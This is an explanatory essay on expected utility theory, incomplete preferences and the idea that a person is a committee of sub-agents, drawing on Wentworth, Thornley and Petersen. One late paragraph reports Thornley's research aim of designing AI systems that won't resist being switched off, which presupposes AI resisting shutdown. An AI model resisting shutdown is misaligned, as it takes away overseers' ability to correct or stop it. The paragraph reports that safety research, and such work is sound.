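# Can a utility function describe a person, or is a person several agents?

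## What a utility function is and what counts as a sub-agent

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Expected utility theory extends this to risky options, called lotteries. It describes a person as ranking lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the theory to model how people choose, and philosophers mostly use it as a standard of rational choice.

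Critics of the theory as an account of people often raise two objections together. The first is that people do not choose the way the theory says. The second is that a person is really several agents, so describing how these sub-agents interact, as one might describe a parliament through its members, will work better than any single utility function. These objections are separate, because proof that people break the theory's rules would not by itself show that a person is made up of several agents.

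### The axioms and the theorem

Utility theory grew out of gambling problems. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. As the philosopher Lara Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, this rule has strange consequences. For example, a gamble might pay $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, and someone following Pascal's rule should pay any finite sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead, which he took to be the logarithm of total wealth for everybody. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern let the utility function differ from person to person. They showed that a person's preferences between pairs of lotteries are enough to determine it, provided those preferences obey certain axioms.

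In the axioms, A ≽ B means that the person likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B means that the person is indifferent between them, and pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C can each be an outcome or a lottery.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The person can rank every pair of options, ties included.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
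- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone must be able to rank making two more people literate against letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity seems wrong to people who feel that $10 isn't worth any risk of death, however small, though the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Most rival theories drop or weaken independence, an axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern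 never stated. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) credits John Nash and Jacob Marschak with stating it first.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the lottery L gives to the outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on. The converse holds as well: anyone who maximises an expected utility satisfies the axioms. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u works, then so does any v = a·u + b with a positive, and nothing else does, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

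Because of this freedom, preferences alone don't set a common scale for comparing two people's utilities. Two people may rank every lottery identically even though one loves the top option and the other merely tolerates it. The same problem arises between two parts of one person, so anyone who wants to add up the utilities of sub-agents has to base the common scale on something other than their preferences.

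### Measuring a utility

Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. To find u(Bangkok), we offer the person a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until the person is indifferent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, this happens at p = 3/4. The gamble's expected utility is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If the scale instead ran from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, u(Bangkok) would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from worst to best.

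A plain ranking of the three cities would not be enough for this. Any three rising numbers would record the ranking, so averages of such numbers mean nothing. For example, a lottery with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one with even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second lottery's average to 5, above the first's.

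Given Bangkok's measured utility, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/8, so the theory also implies that the person should be indifferent between the toss and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise). The independence axiom permits this step because it lets us replace Bangkok in the toss with the gamble that the person finds equally good. The proof of the theorem repeats this replacement for every outcome until each lottery has become some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Lotteries can then be ranked by their chance of the best outcome. Someone who consistently prefers either the toss or the 3/8 gamble to the other has broken an axiom.

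### Three things the claim can mean

"People have utility functions" can mean that some function fits their choices, that the brain computes one, or that people ought to choose as if they had one. These meanings are easy to confuse because all three use the same formula.

The distinction between fitting a utility function and computing one also appears in the philosophy of expected utility theory. Buchak distinguishes formalists, who think utility is a convenient way to represent preferences and refers to nothing real, from psychological realists, who think it corresponds to something like the strength of a desire. Even psychological realism doesn't imply that the brain computes expected utility, since a desire can have a strength without any part of the brain calculating a weighted average. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg deny that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's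 can establish what a person's utilities are or justify the rule that people should maximise them.

An argument under the online post *Against utility functions* (2014) went wrong on this point. The post's author complained that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is full of hidden assumptions, such as that a person knows probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision and can work out the answer in time to act. A commenter correctly replied that the theorem doesn't assume this, and added that a machine that consults an explicit utility function before each act would need such abilities. The complaint still applies to the claim that a brain computes expected utilities, because a brain has limited precision and time.

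Whether a person's preferences are complete also depends on what "preference" means. Most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgment that one option is better, and a person may lack such a judgment. If a preference is instead just whatever the person would choose, preferences are automatically complete, because a person faced with two options will end up with one of them.

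Choices can test whether a utility function fits a person's behaviour, and brain recordings can test whether the brain computes one, but no experiment settles how people ought to choose. A person who violates the axioms may have made a mistake, or the axioms may be the wrong standard. One commenter under *Against utility functions* blamed the axioms, because intelligent people go on violating them even after being shown that they do. Another thought that people are trying to meet the standard and do not know how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the maximising rule is still the prevailing philosophical theory of how to take means to one's ends, though it has serious rivals.

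### When a utility function is empty

Some utility function may fit any behaviour, not just a person's choices. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala granted that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but doubted that this was the most useful model. A commenter, timtyler, replied that the function need not be complex. The commenter's construction starts with any model that turns what a person perceives into what the person does. At each moment, it assigns utility 1 to the action the model produces and 0 to every other possible action, then chooses the action with the highest utility. The result behaves exactly like the original model and is formally a utility maximiser.

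Other commenters objected to this construction. One said that utilities belong to outcomes, and that an action rarely forces a single outcome. Another said that by this standard atoms are agents too, since they would count as wanting to follow Brownian motion and doing so optimally. The most damaging reply was that the construction "enables no predictions", because one must know what the person did before one can assign that action a utility of 1. Sotala added that the utilities add no information to the underlying model. In defence of the construction, timtyler said that a common format lets one compare different kinds of agent and apply general theorems to them.

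The critics have the stronger argument. A function that gives 1 to whatever happened contains no more information than a record of what happened, so comparing two such functions amounts to comparing two records. The construction proves that a utility function in this weak sense always exists, so its existence shouldn't count as a discovery about people.

A utility function can be equally empty in less obvious ways. A function that makes the person indifferent among all outcomes is consistent with any behaviour, as a commenter noted under another forum post, *Humans don't generally have utility functions*. Redescribing the outcomes can have the same effect. Buchak discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering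 to staying at home because he does not want to be a coward. His preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity. The circle disappears if staying at home when the alternative is Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

For Maurice the redescription seems fair, since turning down a mountain does feel different to him. But if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no outcome appears in more than one choice, so no two choices can conflict and nobody can violate the axioms. Most philosophers therefore want a rule about which outcomes count as different. Broome's rule separates two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one of them, which requires an outside standard of rationality. Rival rules depend on whether the person does prefer one, or on whether the outcomes differ in some property that the person wants or wants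 to avoid. To apply these rules, an investigator must already know a good deal about the person's mind.

A utility description is informative only if the investigator describes the outcomes in advance and the function then stays stable and predicts new choices. A function that may change at any moment for trivial reasons is hardly different from no function. A stable function can still lead to different choices at different times. Someone who wants an apple after eating an orange, and an orange after eating an apple, may have one constant taste for variety. That explanation is harder to defend for someone who keeps paying to swap the apple for the orange and back without eating either.

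Simple utility functions can pass this test. One commenter under Sotala's post pointed to microeconomics, which predicts that people will buy less of a good when its price rises, other things equal. Sotala accepted that a utility function can be a useful simplified model in such cases, which is a modest claim but, unlike timtyler's, could turn out false.

### Criteria, processes and agents

A sub-agent is a part of a person that has its own goals and influences the person's choices to pursue them. A unitary description explains choices by one stable set of preferences, which need not fit expected utility theory. A plural description uses two or more sets and a rule for combining them. A plural description may be convenient even if people have no sub-agents, so writers who say that a person is "many" may mean only that this description is convenient, or they may mean that the person contains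 sub-agents.

In the weakest sense, saying that a person is several agents means that the person applies several criteria. A buyer compares one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks, because a different feature stands out each time. Such a buyer can have circular preferences. Still, safety is something the buyer cares about, and it has no aims of its own.

A stronger claim is that several processes produce the choice. One example is decision field theory, a psychological model by Busemeyer and Townsend that Sotala summarises. Suppose option A pays 200 in one state of the world and −200 in the other, while option B pays −500 and +500. In the model, the person's attention wanders between the two states. Support builds for A while they attend to the first state and for B while they attend to the second, and they act when support for one option reaches a threshold. The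 same person may therefore take A today and B tomorrow. This random variation in choices between the same options is called choice noise. The payoffs the person cares about stay fixed, and neither the attention process nor the threshold has goals of its own.

Only the strongest version of the claim is about several agents. *Humans don't generally have utility functions* proposes that people run on a large collection of ad hoc rules. A commenter suggested instead a committee of rational agents, each with its own utility function, and the author replied that these were perhaps two names for the same thing. But they need not be the same. A rule such as "eat what is on the plate" applies when its condition holds and does nothing otherwise, whereas an agent that wants food will look for another way to get it if someone takes the plate away. Evidence for sub-agents in the full sense would have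 to show part of a person pursuing a goal by new means when the old ones fail, and doing so against what the rest of the person is after.

Sub-agents might also coexist or succeed one another. Coexisting sub-agents are present at the same time and compete over a single choice. Successive ones are in control one at a time, like the person who sets an alarm in the evening and the person who switches it off in the morning, and each may be perfectly consistent while in control. Observing behaviour is often not enough to distinguish these cases. A commenter under *Against utility functions* discussed a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. He seems to be two selves taking turns, but the commenter thought he wants intimacy and freedom all the time and notices whichever he lacks. On that reading, he has two criteria but no sub-agents.

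### Why a violation does not show plurality

A person with a single, stable set of preferences can still violate the axioms. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and judges every lottery solely by its worst possible outcome. She can rank all options without cycles, and her rule never changes. Yet she violates continuity, because no gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok. Any chance of Amsterdam makes the gamble as bad as Amsterdam, and with no such chance it is as good as Cardiff. She also violates independence, because she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam but becomes indifferent when each is mixed half and half with Amsterdam. She is extremely cautious, but we don't need a second agent to explain her choices. There are also respectable theories of milder departures from the axioms. Buchak notes that weaker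 axioms can still yield a utility function and a probability function for a person who maximises something other than expected utility. Prospect theory, the best-known descriptive rival to expected utility theory, also models a single chooser.

A person made up of several agents could still behave consistently. The commenter who proposed the committee of rational agents expected it to choose irrationally now and then if it voted or drew lots for a chairman. But the commenter added that members who knew one another's utility functions might bargain and agree on a single joint function, and the committee would then look like one consistent person from the outside.

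Choice data could show a pattern in a person's violations of the axioms. Buchak discusses how to interpret people whose choices are only roughly consistent, such as a woman who usually gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm. It is natural to attribute to her the nearest set of preferences that obeys the axioms and treat the occasional late morning as a lapse. But some people's choices might cluster around two such sets, with a natural division between them, and one could then suppose that the person is "of two minds in a very particular way". Scattered lapses would not justify that. The choices on each side of the division would have to be consistent with one another, and remain so when the person faces options that weren't used to draw the division.

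## Incomplete preferences and the committee that must agree

One argument for sub-agents starts by dropping completeness, the axiom that a person can rank every pair of options, and keeping most of the rest of expected utility theory. Mathematically, the resulting preferences look like those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and which acts only when all of them agree. It is harder to establish whether people contain anything like this committee.

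### Choosing with a set of utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without assuming that any two options are comparable. He thought that completeness, like other axioms of the theory, misdescribes real life, and that unlike them it is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. In his theory a person still has a utility function, and if she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But she may have no preference between two lotteries even when one has a higher expected utility. Aumann (1964) corrected another of the paper's theorems, which was false as first stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of continuity.

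A single function of this kind doesn't record which pairs the person leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered that information by using a set of functions. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, and the prizes form a compact metric space (a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets). Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

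L ≽ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ(L) is the expected utility of L calculated with the function u. If some functions in the set favour L and others favour M, the person has no preference between them. If the set needs only one function, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates such a set with someone who cares about love and money and is choosing between two careers. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. She has no exact exchange rate between love and money. If love counts for 0.4 and money for 0.6, accountancy gets 6 and music gets 4. If the weights are reversed, music gets 6 and accountancy gets 4. Both weightings are acceptable, so she has no preference between the careers.

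She isn't indifferent either. Suppose the accountancy job now comes with a raise that lifts its money score to 11. Its totals become 6.6 and 4.4, so she prefers it to the original job, but music still scores higher on the second weighting. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls such an improvement a sweetening. If she had been indifferent between accountancy and music, any sweetening would have made her prefer accountancy. The difference between indifference and having no preference either way is hard to see in a single choice. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage was already discussing this difficulty in 1954.

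Representing a person by a set of utility functions has an odd consequence for choices under risk. Suppose a third career, teaching, scores 4.8 for both love and money. Its total is 4.8 on either weighting, so our chooser has no preference between it and either accountancy or music. But a coin toss between accountancy and music has an expected utility of 5 on both weightings, so she must prefer the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither of its prizes to teaching. This violates a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls Negative Dominance: anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. The paper proves that this principle and independence can't both hold if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Someone who finds the principle compelling therefore has a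 reason to reject representing preferences by sets of utility functions.

There is some evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites findings in experimental psychology that preferences shift over very short periods. The paper acknowledges that random shifts alone would fit complete preferences plus choice noise, so it puts more weight on the finding that preferences also shift systematically with how options are presented. A single agent could show both kinds of shift. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists ordinary reasons a comparison may stay unresolved, such as indistinct options, too little time or too much calculation. Thornley's career chooser has a set of two utility functions because she hasn't settled on an exchange rate, not because a separate agent within her favors music.

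### The pizza committee

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), a post on LessWrong, used incomplete preferences to argue for a multi-agent picture of the mind. Wentworth's main example is an eater who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with either. The eater always keeps whichever of pepperoni or mushroom is already on the plate, whereas an indifferent eater would swap one for the other and back again at no charge.

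This rule has a precedent in economics. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Truman Bewley's inertia condition, under which a person with incomplete preferences gives up a default option only for something she prefers to it. Wentworth's eater treats the current pizza as the default.

We can draw the eater's preferences as arrows from worse pizzas to better ones. Arrows run from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from pepperoni and mushroom to the pizza with both, but no path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth calls preferences consistent if no path leads back to where it started. Someone with circular preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave her worse off by her own preferences. For example, she might pay a little for each swap until she has her original pizza and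 less money.

Because the arrows form no circles, we could number the pizzas so that every arrow points to a higher number, with 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Like Aumann's, it gives a preferred option a higher number, but a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference. We could also give mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2, and either numbering suggests a hidden preference between the two toppings. Wentworth objects that the eater may have no hidden preference, only a real one for keeping the pizza they already have.

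He therefore replaces the single function with a committee. One member cares only about having pepperoni on the pizza, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if it makes neither of them worse off. The first member vetoes any trade of pepperoni for mushrooms and the second vetoes the reverse, but both accept adding either topping to a plain pizza. The committee therefore makes the same choices as the eater.

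Wentworth claims that any consistent preferences over a finite number of options have a committee of this kind. The number of members it needs depends on the order dimension, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the chooser's preferences. The pizza example has order dimension 2. One ranking is cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the other is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. They differ only in the order of mushroom and pepperoni, and each can serve as one member's utility function.

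The order dimension may have little to do with how many parts a mind has. Suppose a person is choosing among ten snacks and ten feasts, each numbered from one to ten. She can't compare any two snacks or any two feasts. She prefers each feast to every snack except the one with the same number, which she can't compare with it. Some committee member must rank the first snack above the first feast, or the committee would prefer the feast. That member can't also rank the second snack above the second feast. Every member ranks the first feast above the second snack and the second feast above the first snack, so the member's ranking would be circular. The same is true of any two pairs, so each of the ten pairs needs its own member, and the committee has at least ten. It would be strange to conclude that she has five times as many parts as the pizza eater.

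Preferences over lotteries do not determine the committee's membership either. Dubra and colleagues showed that the set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense, but we can still add a member whose utility function is the average of two existing members' without changing any decision. Whenever both of them rate one lottery at least as high as another, the new member does too, and we can add a hundred members this way.

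A commenter under the post worried that the committee could have more members than the world has atoms. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so this would happen if order dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Another commenter replied that human preferences are far from random and probably follow a few dimensions that people care about. This seems right, but then those dimensions, such as taste or price, may be criteria that one person applies rather than separate agents.

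### Hidden state and path-dependence

Wentworth's argument also covers preferences that depend on how a person arrived at their present situation, which he calls path-dependence. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities describes his preferences. We can fix this by splitting New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside. We keep splitting states until the preferences no longer depend on the path.

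The traveller can't move directly from one version of New York to the other, because he can't change where he came from. He therefore has no preference between them, and his preferences over the full set of states are incomplete. The committee representation then applies as before. Wentworth modelled this on a financial market. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders, and the market as a whole may have no single utility function.

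Splitting states so freely carries the same danger as redescribing Maurice's outcomes. If every difference in a person's history can make a new state, no preferences are circular. A commenter asked about a person who notices he is going in circles and stops. Wentworth answered that such a person has no true cycle, because his memory has changed even though the pizza in front of him hasn't. But by the same reasoning, someone who never stops paying to go round has no true cycle either, because his memory also changes each time. In another reply Wentworth restricted internal variables to those the system can't choose between, but this doesn't help here, because nobody can choose his own past. As with outcomes, the investigator has to say beforehand which hidden variables matter.

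### From the committee to people

Wentworth extends the argument to people by noting that they generally don't waste resources by going in circles, so their preferences should be roughly consistent. He sees no reason to expect these preferences to be independent of the path, and human behaviour looks strongly path-dependent. He therefore hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers in most situations. He offers this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain sub-agents with competing wants who negotiate with each other.

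*Why Subagents?* also proposes a way to test the hypothesis. Wentworth thinks a machine might someday scan all the connections in a human brain and calculate the preferences embedded in them. He would bet that it would find several separate optimisers negotiating with each other, rather than one. This would be evidence of sub-agents in the full sense, whereas the theorem about committees is compatible with either outcome.

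Some commenters doubted how much the sub-agents contribute to the argument. One worked through several examples and concluded that the argument depends entirely on the unanimity rule. If the parts of a mind can combine in any way, they can produce nearly any pattern of preferences, including circular ones. For instance, the literature around Arrow's theorem shows that majority voting can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are perfectly consistent. Wentworth agreed that the argument depends mostly on how the sub-agents interact. He suggested that in people each sub-agent usually has a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about, and thought this a good model of people who must trade one sacred value against another.

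This makes the hypothesis more specific and easier to doubt. Another commenter thought that a mind whose parts agree unanimously would be unusually unified, and that people with weak self-control look more like groups of competing sub-agents. A third suggested that the sub-agents only appear unanimous if we ignore those too weak to block a given decision. If that is right, the veto rule alone doesn't predict the outcome, and an observer must first know which sub-agents are strong enough to block the decision.

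The rule also gives no answer when there is no current option to keep. If the pizza eater arrives hungry and the waiter offers pepperoni or mushroom, neither is the default. Wentworth replied to this objection that the choice depends on internal structure that the preferences leave out. People still choose in such cases, but their choices can look much less orderly. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that a consumer with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles when forced to choose. Thornley's career chooser might pick accountancy without the raise over music one day, and music over accountancy with the raise another day. Since she also prefers accountancy with the raise to accountancy without it, her choices form a cycle, although her preferences don't.

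The most serious objection was that the representation shows too little about minds. One commenter had thought that people who talk about sub-agents mean "something substantial", and not merely that a person's preferences are incomplete and acyclic. The first of Wentworth's two answers was that having no cycles is a real restriction, which most conceivable systems of preferences would violate. That is true, at least when the states are fixed in advance, but it supports describing a person as consistent rather than as several agents.

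Wentworth's second answer was that minds built from sub-agents with vetoes should be easier for evolution to improve. Such a mind can change in many ways without acquiring circular preferences, whereas most small changes to other kinds of mind would make them wasteful. He therefore conjectured that committee-like behaviour rarely evolves without a committee-like structure. This would connect the representation to something in the head, but he offered no evidence for it. The argument also depends on a committee with vetoes being efficient, and four years later he argued that it isn't.

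### Two vetoes and a contract

In John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew his claim that incomplete preferences needn't cost anything. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI safety, had persuaded him that the members of a committee can do better by making contracts. The post's example has John and David sharing one pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
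|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would accept that swap. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. In each case, the other vetoes the reverse move.

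Treating the missing preferences as ties doesn't produce a utility function here. Mushroom would tie with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would tie with pepperoni, which both of them deny. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when some option is unranked against two others, one of which is preferred to the other. By this test, the earlier eater's preferences over cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both were only weakly incomplete, and a tie between pepperoni and mushroom would have produced a utility function.

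Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can trade it directly, first for anchovy and then for pepperoni. They refuse anchovy because John objects, but they accept pepperoni because both prefer it to mushroom. If they can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first, they keep the mushroom pizza, even though two trades would get them one they both prefer. Decision theorists call this a single-sweetening money pump because the last option is an improved, or "sweetened", version of the first. The committee loses the chance to have a better pizza, though it pays no one.

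Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a contract, signed before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. When both moves happen, John goes from 2 to 3 and David from 1 to 2.

The contract may still be unfair. Suppose that over a hundred evenings John's promise would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would independently turn 30 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. With both promises in force, there are 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 fewer anchovy pizzas and 30 more pepperoni pizzas. John's utility rises by 50 (−20 − 20 + 90), but David's falls by 10 (−10 − 60 + 60), so David won't sign.

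They can fix this with a lottery. At the signing, they draw random numbers so that John's promise binds for certain but David's binds with probability 1/3. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, since 10 appear and 10 disappear. The only expected change is that 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and John and David each gain 10.

This always works if the frequencies respond continuously to the probabilities. Raising the probability of John's promise makes anchovy more common, and raising the probability of David's makes it rarer. If anchovy is rarer with both promises certain than it was without a contract, as in the example, some lower probability for David's promise returns it to its old frequency. If anchovy is more common, some lower probability for John's promise does the same. The only remaining change is then a shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

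A committee can keep signing such contracts as long as its preferences are strongly incomplete. Once they stop being strongly incomplete, any remaining gaps can be treated as ties, and the committee's behaviour fits a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. The utilities in this proof only rank the options, so the proof does not show that the group will maximise expected utility over lotteries, where the sizes of the differences between utilities also matter.

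### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their proof as a sketch and list several of its weaknesses. If John and David have different beliefs about which trades will come up, there may be no pair of probabilities that appeals to both, though people with different beliefs can sometimes make bets instead. John and David also look ahead when signing the contract but not when considering a trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of exchanging it for sausage. A topping's value to them would then depend on how much time was left and what they had learned, and the contract would have to set a policy for all these circumstances instead of a ranking.

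Someone must also enforce the promises. Once the pizza has anchovy on it, David has his second-favourite topping, and keeping his promise would lower his utility by a point. If he breaks it, John is left with anchovy, which he values at 1, when he could have kept mushroom, which he values at 2. John can foresee this, so without enforcement he has good reason not to sign. Two flatmates could rely on their reputations or stake money on keeping their word. It is less clear what would hold a part of a person to such a promise, though people use commitment devices that work somewhat like contracts between their present and later selves.

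Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a process such as natural selection could give a short-sighted agent complete preferences from the start, without any bargaining. But if this happened in people, they would lack the incomplete preferences that were supposed to indicate a committee.

### Gaps without a money pump

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects the conclusion that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. It calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any. *Why Not Subagents?* shows that keeping the current pizza unless both committee members gain can be a dominated strategy, but it doesn't show that every way of choosing with incomplete preferences can be.

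Thornley proposed a different policy, under which an agent never settles on an option worse than one she has already turned down. Suppose she trades accountancy with a raise for music, and can then trade music for accountancy without the raise. She has no preference between the options in either trade, but making both would leave her with a worse version of the job she started with. Under this policy she refuses the second trade, because she has already turned down accountancy with the raise. She only has to remember what she turned down, and can still have no general preference between music and accountancy.

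The pizza example requires looking forward as well. In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley extended the policy to the Caprice Rule. An agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects any sequence whose result is worse than another's on at least one of her utility functions and no better on the rest. She may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If she can see that she could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, she won't keep mushroom, because she could have pepperoni instead. She trades for anchovy, and may then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni.

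The rule suits a single undecided person better than it suits John and David. It allows the sequence that stops at anchovy, which is unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni. A single person who stops there has no complaint by her own preferences. But John's utility has fallen from 2 to 1, and he would have used a veto if he had one. So although the same set of utility functions describes both cases, a committee needs a contract to get through the pizza trades safely, while an undecided person only needs to plan ahead.

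Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades will be available. Even an agent who thinks about the future may not know, when offered anchovy, whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley answered that she can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If pepperoni is then offered with probability 1/2, and she would accept it with probability p, taking anchovy gives her pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. She can compare that lottery with mushroom and avoid it only if she prefers mushroom. She may have no preference between them, in which case neither choice is a mistake by her own standards. Another participant disagreed, arguing that taking anchovy never turns out worse than mushroom and might turn out better. Thornley considered "not worse" too generous, because anchovy is worse than mushroom in one respect and better in another.

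Wentworth also suspected that the rule gradually completes an agent's preferences, since every choice between unranked options restricts later ones. Thornley agreed that this could happen after enough choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. He gave an example of behaviour that the rule permits but that doesn't fit any complete ranking. An agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for a sweetened B. An agent with complete preferences who made the first two trades willingly would be indifferent between A and B, and so would accept the third.

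Thornley then turned to agents that can't see ahead. Such an agent may well miss out on the pepperoni pizza, but since it doesn't know what it missed, it has no reason to change its preferences. Only an outside designer or natural selection could respond to the loss by completing them. Even a designer may gain nothing by doing so. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, and is equally likely to face a situation where choosing A forfeits a better version of A and one where choosing B forfeits a better version of B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of a loss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. A fixed preference for either option wouldn't help unless one situation were more common than the other.

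Sami Petersen gave a formal version of this defence in August 2023. He proved that a suitable rule for choosing among whole plans keeps agents with incomplete preferences from pursuing dominated strategies. The proof makes no assumptions about the size or complexity of the decision tree, so it is also relevant to Wentworth's complaint that the counterexamples used unrealistically small trees. An agent that follows the rule can still do badly if its model of the world is wrong, but it could not have done better given what it knew and valued. Discussion then turned to what Petersen calls trammelling, the possibility that following such a rule makes an agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. The proof that the agent avoids dominated strategies doesn't establish how much its behaviour will still reflect the gaps in its preferences over a long series of choices.

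Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that won't resist being switched off, and he continued to develop the proposal in 2024 and 2025. He has conceded that such an agent's preferences may not stay incomplete. An agent with a preference gap between two options has no obvious reason to protect the gap, because acquiring a preference between them wouldn't lead it to choose anything it now considers worse.

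### How this could be tested in people

We can't tell whether a person is one agent just from seeing them stick to a plan. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets making a plan and carrying it out as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves, and proposes ways of doing this that prevent money pumps. Thornley interprets the same behavior as one agent using a past decision to break a deadlock. Both interpretations predict that the person will follow the plan. Their predictions differ only if the cooperation can fail, as it can when a later self has a reason to defect.

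The pizza trades suggest a more direct test. An experimenter could offer someone a direct exchange of one option for another that she prefers, then offer the same exchange in two steps, with an unranked option in the middle and the freedom to stop there. She would know both steps in advance. A single person with unsettled preferences who plans ahead has no reason to refuse the first step, but a committee whose members can't bind one another does, because a member who dislikes the middle option can expect another to block the second step. If the members can make enforceable contracts, the committee no longer refuses and again looks like one agent from outside.

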